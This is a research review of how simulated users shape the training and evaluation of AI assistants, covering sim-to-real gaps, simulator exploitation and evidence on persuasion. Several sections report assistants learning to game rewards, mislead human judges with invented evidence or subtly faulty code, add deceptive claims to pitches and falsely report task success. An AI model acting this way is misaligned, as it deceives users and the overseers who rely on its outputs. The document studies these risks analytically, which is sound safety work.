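τ-bench is a widely used test of customer service agents. The agent uses software tools to change flight bookings or shop orders in line with a company's policy, while a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, put people in the customer's place. They recruited 451 adults in the United States, gave them the customers' instructions, and had them chat with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks. The researchers then ran the same tasks and the same agent with 31 different simulators.

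The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. The customers' messages may explain the difference. The table compares people with GPT-4o, a typical role-playing simulator.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
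| Polite wording such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as "let's try" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight booking. The human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised for its own confusion and told the agent to add three bags to a booking, even though the agent had just pointed out that it was for a different trip.

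In a smaller comparison by Zhou and colleagues on 50 tasks, people accused the agent more often than GPT-5-mini did, with complaints such as "This is ridiculous", but emotional words appeared in 1.3% of messages from both. These results support a weaker claim than the one Zhou and colleagues make, which is that simulators never express real frustration.

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues built the *User-Sim Index*, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover behaviour: style, the amount and timing of information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. For each behaviour, the program measures how common it is among people ($H$) and with the simulator ($M$), and calculates

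$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

This is 100 when the two match. For GPT-4o's politeness it is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that the simulator and people give afterwards. GPT-4o's six scores are 31.5, 84.4, 74.6, 72.4, 90.4 and 73.7, which average 71.2. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

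The index measures the size of the errors but not their direction. A simulator that is half as polite as people gets the same politeness score as one that is twice as polite. The direction varies between simulators. Developers had specially trained four of the 31 to imitate users or to write like people, and the agent succeeded less often with each of these four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8b, sometimes opened the conversation as though it were the customer service agent, so an agent could fail with it without having made a mistake.

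The human participants may also have behaved differently from real customers. They were acting out somebody else's problem, and a customer with their own money at stake might be less patient. The researchers also discarded conversations in which an LLM judge rated the participant's role-play as poor, which may have removed some awkward but realistic behaviour. If so, the gap between simulators and real customers is larger than the measured one.

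### Do stronger models play users better?

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) argues that better assistants make worse simulated users. Developers train assistants to be clear, thorough and accommodating, while real users are often vague, brief and stubborn.

Naous and colleagues tested whether an assistant could divert a simulated user from its original request. The simulated user asks a question, such as who sang "I'm a Nut", and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and suggests exploring unusual musical instruments instead. A judge model then checks whether the user insists on the original question. UserLM-8b, which they trained on real users' messages, did so in 95% of conversations, compared with 89% for GPT-4o-mini and only 71% for GPT-4o, the stronger assistant. GPT-4o therefore dropped its question in 29% of conversations, after a single suggestion and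 no argument.

In another test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, reverted to the assistant's role and gave an answer in 61% of cases, compared with 20% for GPT-4o-mini.

The pattern isn't uniform even in these experiments. The larger of two Llama models kept to its question more often than the smaller one (78% vs. 55%). Neither test has a human baseline, and some real people would accept the diversion.

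Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with programming and mathematics. Its average score was 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They regard the lower figure as more realistic. But no people attempted these tasks, so the experiment can't show which figure is closer to the score GPT-4o would get with real users, and UserLM-8b's trouble with the customer service tasks is a reason for caution about the lower one.

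Newer models have weakened the claim that better assistants make worse simulated users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, responded to answers and expressed themselves. An algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour. The researchers measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across these groups, using a divergence that is 0 when the distributions match.

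| User | Divergence from real users, coding | Divergence from real users, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.364 | 0.520 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Two of the strongest assistants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, came closest to real users among the general-purpose models, and GPT-5.4 did better than its smaller version. But the larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one, so a more capable model isn't always a better simulated user. UserLM-8b's figures may overstate its performance because it was trained on WildChat conversations that overlap with the test data.

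Even the most realistic simulators still differed greatly from real users. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely express, and failed to reproduce users who are terse and give orders. It did reproduce other forms of resistance, such as rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out errors, so a simulator can be too friendly without agreeing to everything.

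Mehri and colleagues also found that many simulators behave similarly, especially those from the same developer. This adds to the doubt about the persuasion experiments, where success with a second simulator may reflect weaknesses it shares with the first.

### An agent that adapts to its simulator

Training can make these differences worse. *Simulator exploitation* means learning habits that raise reward only because of one simulator's quirks. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, looked for it in agents that carry out requests such as booking a business trip under a company's travel rules.

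Their reward is calculated by a program and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The program counts how many database entries differ from the correct final state, and the agent earns reward as that number falls. If eight entries differ at the start and an action corrects four of them, the agent earns 0.5 for correcting half of them. The agent loses reward if an action breaks a rule.

Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user both times, and changed only the simulator's *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulator nearly always picks the most probable wording, so it responds to similar messages in similar ways. At 1.0, its responses vary much more.

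The agent that practised with the predictable user earned more reward in training, and earned it sooner. The researchers tested both agents with GPT-4.1 as the user. In the retail tasks, the score of the agent trained at 0.1 peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while the agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved and eventually overtook it. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user again, the first agent's score stayed high throughout. A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have seen no reason to stop training, even as the agent got worse with other users.

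Zeng and colleagues conclude from the scores that the agent had learned to exploit the simulator, for instance by phrasing questions to draw out extra hints. A more ordinary explanation is that the agent had trained with too narrow a range of wording and handled other wording badly. Reading the conversations could help to distinguish the two explanations. If the agent had learned to exploit the simulator, its questions should increasingly get DeepSeek-V3.2 to reveal details it was instructed to withhold, and the same questions should get GPT-4.1 to reveal less.

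In either case, a reward based on checkable facts didn't prevent the problem. Flattery doesn't affect a database check, but the simulated user still decides what information to provide and when to approve an action. If the user's rating is the reward, the agent can also adapt to whatever the simulator rates highly. GPT-4.1 is also a substitute for real users, so this experiment shows a loss when the agent moves from one simulator to another but doesn't measure the loss with people.

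### How people and models change their minds

A simulated user's cooperation and politeness affect how easily an assistant completes a task. Whether influencing the user increases the assistant's reward depends more on how the user's beliefs change, and researchers have directly compared belief changes in simulated users with those in people.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants gave their view on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read three Reddit comments, and gave their view again. Six language models then simulated each participant. They received that person's starting view, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality traits, along with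 the same comments.

The models changed their answers more often than people did, but usually by a single step. People who changed their answers tended to move further. On average, the models' answers moved slightly more than people's.

The average change in belief can mislead. Suppose that, after reading an argument, one real person in ten moves three steps, four simulated users in ten move one step, and everyone else doesn't move. The average movement is 0.3 steps for people and 0.4 for the simulator, which looks like a good match. But the simulator overstates how many people move slightly and misses the large moves. If somebody acts on a new belief only after moving at least two steps, one real person in ten would act and no simulated user would.

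Five of the six models showed no overall tendency to end up more for or against the statements than the people they were simulating, but their answers for individual participants were off by 0.64 to 0.82 steps on average. Llama-3.3-70B, the model with a significant bias, was off by 0.90. The models also failed to predict which comments people found convincing. Pohl and colleagues compared the models' rankings with the participants' using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, and every model scored between −0.04 and 0.02.

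People disagreed about which comments were convincing, but each model tended to favour the same comments whichever participant it was playing. An assistant trained with such a simulator could find one kind of argument that works on nearly every simulated user, and would then have little reason to adapt to the individual.

These results also depended on giving the models each participant's real starting view. When the models had to guess it from the person's characteristics, they produced too many moderate views, and the final views of all six models then differed significantly from people's. Training conversations often begin with an invented user, so the simulator has no real starting view. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may also build up over several rounds, as each slightly unrealistic view becomes the starting point for the next round. This matters for training on whole conversations,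 but it remains a prediction because they tested only one round.

Leaving demographic and personality information out of the personas had no consistent effect on how well the models matched people. Some models also reacted to details that had no noticeable effect on the participants. Agreeableness predicted changes of view for Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, and ethnicity and education did so for GPT-5.2. The researchers used a loose statistical threshold, so any one of these effects could be due to chance. If they are real, an assistant could learn to treat people differently because of a pattern that exists only in the simulator, much as the assistant in the earlier experiment learned to target users who liked red.

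*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used real changes of mind recorded on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changed their view. Chen and colleagues collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair containing one marked and one unmarked reply to the same post. Eight models took the role of the person who wrote the post and decided, for each reply separately, whether it had changed their view.

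The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, when guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues report this as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Half of the replies had succeeded, so here kappa is simply

$$\kappa = 1 - 2 \times \text{error rate}$$

An error rate of 41.1% gives 0.178, the best result (GPT-5.5), and one of 46.1% gives about 0.08, the worst (GPT-4o-mini).

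The models made different kinds of mistake. Four were too receptive, three were too resistant, and one made both kinds of error about equally often. The extremes are far apart:

| | Convincing replies it rejected | Unconvincing replies it accepted | All replies it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.0% | 37.6% | 79.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| The people who wrote the posts | – | – | 50% |

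The first two columns give shares of all replies, and the last column is calculated from them. Using the same arguments, an assistant trained to change minds would succeed more than twice as often with the first model as with the second. Some of the apparent gullibility may be an artefact, because a person may leave a reply unmarked if they never read it or if an earlier one had already convinced them. This can't explain why other models rejected so many replies that had changed a person's mind.

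The models also responded to different features of an argument than people did. People were more likely to change their view when a reply brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. The models gave less weight than people to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility, such as claims of expertise. An assistant trained with these models would have an incentive to claim expertise, which might impress real people less, and less incentive to use emotional pressure, which might work better on them.

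All eight models were more resistant when they judged the exchange as an outside observer than when they played the person who wrote the post. Williams and colleagues used an outside observer model in their action-advice setting to estimate how likely the user was to go ahead with a risky act. Asking the role-playing model instead might produce a higher estimate from the same conversation, and so a larger incentive to influence the user.

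"Gullible" is too simple a label, because the same simulator can change its view too often but not far enough, or resist an emotional story but accept a claim of authority. A developer therefore needs to know how the simulator responds to the particular kinds of influence that the assistant might learn.

### Rewarding manipulation that fails and hiding manipulation that works

In the example of the wavering user, playing down the risk increases the total reward, without discounting, only if it raises the chance of buying the shares by more than a third. Errors in the simulator can make the measured increase fall above that threshold when the true increase is below it, or the reverse.

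This can happen even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose the assistant has two ways of playing down the risk, and each raises a real person's chance of buying by 0.2. The simulator overestimates one effect as 0.4 and underestimates the other as 0, so its average is correct. But training favours the version that seems to raise the chance by 0.4, because that is above the threshold. With real people, neither version would reach the threshold. The more ways of influencing the user an assistant tries, the more likely it is to find one that the simulator overestimates. It is therefore only limited reassurance that five of Pohl and colleagues' six models showed no overall bias.

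The developer may at least notice this error from real people's poor ratings, though a tactic that fails on most people may succeed with a few.

A simulator can also be less vulnerable than real users, and this error is harder to notice. A real user may be lonely, short of sleep, in debt, or used to relying on the assistant after months of conversations. If the simulator doesn't reproduce how such a person reacts, exploiting the weakness earns no reward in training, and a safety test with the same simulator shows no problem. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present but hidden.

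Training on conversations that end before the user has regrets, as in the earlier examples of the shares and the failed booking, can teach a model to manipulate. A safety test that ends at the same point won't reveal the harm.

Life outside the conversation can also protect people from influence. The wavering user might talk to a sister who knows the friend's company is in trouble, or change their mind after a night's sleep. A simulated user can do neither, so its changed beliefs may last until the end of the conversation when a real person's would have faded. Leaving out the rest of the user's life can so make influence look less harmful than it is, more effective than it is, or both.

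### When one model is both user and rater

When the simulator also provides the reward, as in RLVER, the assistant can benefit from errors in how the simulated user changes and in how that user rates the result.

Zhou and colleagues measured the second kind separately. They had GPT-5.1 read the human customers' conversations with the agent and answer the same survey the customers had answered. It rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the customers did, by 55% of the width of the scale, and its overall score was 18% higher. It was slightly stricter than the customers about whether the agent had completed the task.

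A generous rater can distort training when it is more generous to worse replies, for example because it overlooks what they leave out. If it instead adds one point to every conversation, the ranking stays the same, and algorithms such as GRPO learn from the differences between conversations' scores. Zhou and colleagues' averages don't show how often raters are more generous to worse replies.

With the wavering user, two small errors can create an incentive that neither would create alone. Suppose real people's chance of buying would rise by 0.2. As before, buying adds 3 points to the next rating, and the thinner first answer loses 1 point.

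| Who changes and who rates | Expected gain | Points lost now | Does influence pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people do both | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 1.0 | No |
| User too easily swayed, accurate rating | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 1.0 | No |
| Realistic user, rater too lenient about the thin answer | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.7 | No |
| Both errors | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |

When one model both plays the user and rates the answers, there is reason to expect its errors in the two roles to skew the results in the same direction. A simulated user who doesn't notice that an answer leaves out the main risk is both more likely to buy the shares and less likely to mark the answer down. The errors could still offset each other, for instance if the simulated user is hard to sway but rates leniently.

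Using a different language model as the rater may help less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with each other about persuasive arguments considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so a second model may well miss the same omission.

A check of the facts doesn't share this weakness, but its results can differ sharply from users' judgments. τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the database ends in the expected state and 0 otherwise. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the human customers considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. The researchers conclude that the check is too rigid because it can mark a valid alternative solution as a failure, and later audits found faults in this version of the test. But some of the satisfied customers may have believed an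 agent that wrongly reported success. In those conversations, the reward of 0 was correct, and using the customer's rating instead would have rewarded a false claim.

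## Does what is learned on simulated users hold for real people?

An assistant trained on simulated users might learn ways of helping that also work with real people, but ways of influencing that don't. The reverse is also possible, and either skill could carry over in a weaker form. Experiments with real people have tested helpfulness more thoroughly than influence.

### Helpfulness when only the simulator changes

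In the CollabLLM study, Wu and colleagues found that real users were more satisfied with an assistant trained with a simulated user. They didn't vary the simulator, so their result can't show how much the choice of simulator mattered. Suh and colleagues tested this by training several assistants, changing only the simulator. Each assistant started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and was trained with the same algorithm, two LLM judges and scoring instructions.

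They made four simulators from one 14-billion-parameter model:

- a plain role-playing simulator
- a role-playing simulator that started from a real person's opening message in WildChat and wrote the rest
- a role-playing simulator with a randomly chosen persona
- a learned simulator, which they had trained on what people wrote in WildChat.

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. After each message, the participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked the better one and continued the conversation from it, for at least five turns. A tie counted as half a win.

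| Assistant | Compared with | Share of choices won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-playing simulator | The assistant before training | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the learned simulator | The assistant before training | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the learned simulator | Trained with the plain role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

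Participants could detect a benefit from training the assistant with the learned simulator, but not from training it with the plain role-playing one. They often described the assistant trained with the learned simulator as more personal and more aware of context. They liked the other assistant's complete drafts and tidy structure, but often found it stiff and full of bullet points.

The training rewards were of almost no use in predicting this difference. The next table shows the judges' average scores out of 100 for each assistant with each simulator. The last row is for a second learned simulator, which Suh and colleagues trained on later WildChat conversations and used only for testing. Some simulators are harder to satisfy than others, so scores are comparable within a row but not between rows.

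| Simulator used in the test | Before training | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with role-play, real opening | Trained with role-play, persona | Trained with learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
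| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the learned simulator does best in every row, including those for role-playing simulators it had never met. The assistant trained on plain role-play falls 9.6 points behind it when both are tested with the learned simulator. A developer who tested each assistant only with its own training partner would miss most of this difference, because the first gained 21.6 points there and the second gained 20.0. Testing an assistant with a simulator it hasn't practised on is therefore a useful check, and much cheaper than recruiting people.

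The gap can also widen as the conversation goes on. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the learned simulator to the one trained on role-play with a real opening. When the learned simulator played the user, both did worse in longer conversations, but the assistant trained on role-play declined faster. It had practised on cooperative, well-organised follow-ups and had not learned to handle vague or withheld information. The difference between their scores stayed about the same at every length when a role-playing simulator played the user instead. Human participants' preference for the assistant trained with the learned simulator also tended to grow in later turns, although there were too few choices per turn to be sure.

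Some of the advantage comes from real opening messages. On WildBench, a benchmark built from 1,024 difficult real conversations, other LLM judges checked each assistant's reply against a list of about 11 requirements. The assistant met 51.1% of them before training, 53.6% after plain role-play, 56.6% after role-play with a real opening, 57.7% with personas, and 61.5% after practice with the learned simulator. The learned simulator's lead over plain role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Realism therefore mattered most on tasks where a good answer depends on what the user wants, and on those tasks it is also hardest to check whether the assistant has served the user well.

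### Was the whole conversation necessary?

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant turn by turn, without a simulator. They took real WildChat conversations, stopped each one after a user's message, had the assistant write the next reply and rewarded that reply alone. On WildBench, this assistant won between 57.3% and 63.0% of comparisons against each of the three assistants trained on role-play, and tied with the one trained with the learned simulator (49.3%).

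WildBench favours turn-by-turn training because it tests a single reply in a recorded conversation. When the assistants held whole conversations with simulators, the one trained with the learned simulator did better every time, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. Whole-conversation training may therefore be worse than no simulation if the simulator is poor, and with a good simulator its extra benefit was small in this study. Suh and colleagues didn't compare these two assistants with real users.

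Their result for plain role-play seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing simulator. Several differences could explain this. CollabLLM's simulator had detailed instructions, including the goal document. Its assistant was larger and had practised document writing, the task the participants later did. The confidence interval for plain role-play also includes a small benefit. Together, the studies suggest that training with role-playing simulators can help an assistant work with real people, but that a developer can't count on it.

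### Why the Berkeley study says little about influence

LLM judges gave the reward, so replies that pleased the simulated user earned nothing extra unless the judges also scored them highly. Nobody tested the finished assistants for flattery or deception. The study therefore shows how helpful habits transfer to real people, but it doesn't show whether manipulative habits would transfer too.

The human test would also have missed most delayed influence. Participants continued from whichever reply they preferred, so the two assistants shared a single conversation. If an early reply had changed what a participant believed or wanted, both assistants would have been talking to the changed participant on the next turn. This design is good for comparing replies, but neither assistant could gain an advantage over the other by changing the user first and getting approval later. The CollabLLM participants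 each talked to one assistant throughout, which would allow such an effect, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure changes in belief.

### Messages that win over a simulated audience

More direct evidence on influence comes from training on single messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. The title is their name for competitive success that sacrifices honesty or safety.

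The model received a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote two messages that were meant to be persuasive but faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience chose. In the other, which El and Zou call text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

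Nobody replies to these messages, so the model can't benefit from changing a person and then talking to them again. The experiment tests feedback gaming in a single turn. Its advantage is that El and Zou measured both how often the messages won and how often they contained something harmful.

GPT-4o checked the messages for harm. In the sales task, it looked for unfair or deceptive claims. In the other two tasks, "disinformation" meant numbers or statistics that weren't in the source, so the check would count a correct number from the model's own knowledge and miss a false claim without a number. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem, averaged over three runs of the check.

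| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
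| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the rates rose, but the relative increases that El and Zou emphasise sound larger than the absolute ones. Disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is about three more posts in every hundred. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57.1%, which is about five more pitches out of 1,024. Small rates can still matter for a company that publishes millions of messages.

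Their summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. In the version with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%.

Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell by 14.7% and 28.9% under the two training methods, even though the posts became more popular with the simulated audience. Training Qwen on winning messages increased misrepresentation in its sales pitches but hardly made them more successful, with a win rate of 50.08% against the original model. Deception and appeal often increased together in this experiment, but not always.

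El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the country, with GPT-4o-mini still playing everyone. The models' messages again became more successful, and misrepresentation and populist language again increased on average. But disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. In seven of the 20 combinations of model, training method and problem, the problem became less common, compared with two for the original audience. If describing the simulated audience differently can change which harms a model learns, it is hard to predict from one simulator which harms would appear after training on real people.

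### What the human test of the sales pitches showed

To test whether pitches that appealed to simulated users also appealed to real people, El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. One pitch in each pair came from the original Llama model and the other from the version trained with text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

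This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make messages more appealing to people. The statistical test treats the 925 choices as independent, but they came from 38 people who judged the same few products, so the uncertainty is greater than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies.

The result doesn't show that deception made the pitches more appealing. The trained version of Llama misrepresented the product in 2.6% of its pitches. If the 49 products were typical, one or two of their pitches would have done so. Even if every participant had chosen those pitches, they would have raised the overall figure by only one or two percentage points. Most of the 6.2-point gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, unless the automatic check missed many misrepresentations.

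The participants also had little chance to punish a false claim. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained Qwen or Llama model advertises a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description doesn't mention the material. A shopper who sees only the pitch can't know that the detail was added, but a buyer who receives a plastic case might leave an angry review. El and Zou accept that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts, and suggest that training on human feedback might therefore produce less of this behaviour.

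### People who were misled after training on a stand-in

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that habits learned from a substitute for human judgement can also mislead real people. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a *reward model* usually learns to predict people's ratings and then stands in for the raters during training. A reward model acts as a simulated rater, though it doesn't write messages as a user simulator does.

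In one task, the assistant read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Wen and colleagues paid 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge whether each answer was correct, and 10 students of computing or electronics to do the same for the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned bonuses for accurate judgments.

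Training raised the share of answers and programs that people approved by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, but it hardly raised the share that were correct. On questions that the assistant got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model made for this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programs that were wrong both times, acceptance rose by 18.3 points.

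Without being instructed to mislead anyone, the assistant had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that were hard to read and failed only on less obvious inputs.

The programming reward helps explain why this worked on people. In a pilot study, the students usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the collection. This crude reward matched people's judgements almost as closely as people matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The two tests missed the same errors as the students did, so a faulty program that passed them was likely to fool the students too.

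The models were small and from 2023, and the people judging had only a few minutes, so the exact rates may not apply to current assistants or careful users. Each judgement also concerned a single output, and the assistant didn't learn to change people's beliefs early in a conversation to benefit later.

### Training on how people changed their minds

In the closest experiments on conversations, models learned from real people instead of simulated users. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, although people could leave after two and still be paid.

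The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the program sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of two Llama models by 2.32 percentage points on average. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

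The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points, but Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that the false claims were what persuaded people. When they told the largest Llama model to use invented information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. The number of checkable claims mattered more than their accuracy, with each additional claim adding about 0.3 points of persuasion. A reward for changing minds can therefore make an assistant less truthful even if the false claims don't make it more persuasive, because the reward pushes the model to make more claims than it can get right.

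This method resembles whole-conversation training in that it chooses replies for their effect on what the person believes, but it only selects among replies and doesn't change the persuading model's weights. It also learned from real people, so it doesn't test whether influence learned on simulated users would work on them.

Training on successful examples has given mixed results. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive conversations, but this didn't significantly increase persuasion. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested single texts on 835 people and found nearly the opposite. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on conspiracy websites so that it wouldn't refuse to write persuasive text. Training it further to imitate human-directed arguments increased attitude change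 by 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage, which trained the model to prefer arguments that had changed people's attitudes over arguments that hadn't, added only 0.03, which wasn't significant.

In the same experiment, GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did, so reading one text may have been too weak a treatment to reveal small differences. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that optimising for influence will always increase influence on real people.

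### How far people can be moved

Conversation can influence real people, so it matters whether a model's influence on simulated users carries over to them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the political issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a conversation about a neutral topic did, and the models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

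The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information in their replies. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The models also influenced what people did. In a separate test with real money, they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

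The researchers instructed these models to persuade but didn't train them to do it. The experiment therefore shows what an assistant could gain by influencing people, but not whether training with simulated users would teach it how to influence them. Such training might even teach the wrong method, because the models that Chen and colleagues tested preferred replies close to the original post. An assistant trained with such a simulator could learn to echo the user, although supplying many new claims would influence real people more.

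### Does the size of the effect carry over?

In El and Zou's sales test, the trained model won 55.9% of comparisons judged by the simulated audience and 56.2% of those judged by people. El and Zou call this strong transfer, but they tested only one of their trained models on people, with one kind of product, and the human figure could easily be off by three points or more. In the Berkeley experiment, by contrast, helpfulness improved greatly in simulation but showed no detectable gain with people.

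Results for persuasion over several turns can be compared only roughly. Cheng and You's simulated receivers used a seven-step scale, on which one step is about 17 points out of 100. Training added the equivalent of about 1 point with Qwen as the receiver, 3 with Llama and 5.5 with Mistral. In the UK experiment with real people, the reward model added 2.3 points for the Llama persuaders and about 0.6 for models that their developers had already trained extensively. These human results are within or just below the simulated range, but the methods and topics differ, so this could be a coincidence. The simulated results also differ by a factor of five, so a developer with only one of those receivers couldn't have known whether to expect a negligible effect or a substantial one.

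The importance of influence also depends on how long it lasts, which can't be measured with a simulated user that exists only for the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change in their views remained. A simulator that treats a change of mind as lasting therefore overstates the effect, though part of the effect does persist.

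These figures are averages over paid participants who discussed politics, so they are weak evidence of how a lonely or indebted user would respond to an assistant that had learned to recognise such users. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points in the UK study. That result measures whether personal details make a political argument more convincing, whereas the assistants that Williams and colleagues trained used such details to decide which users would reward harmful advice.

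### When real users supplied the ratings

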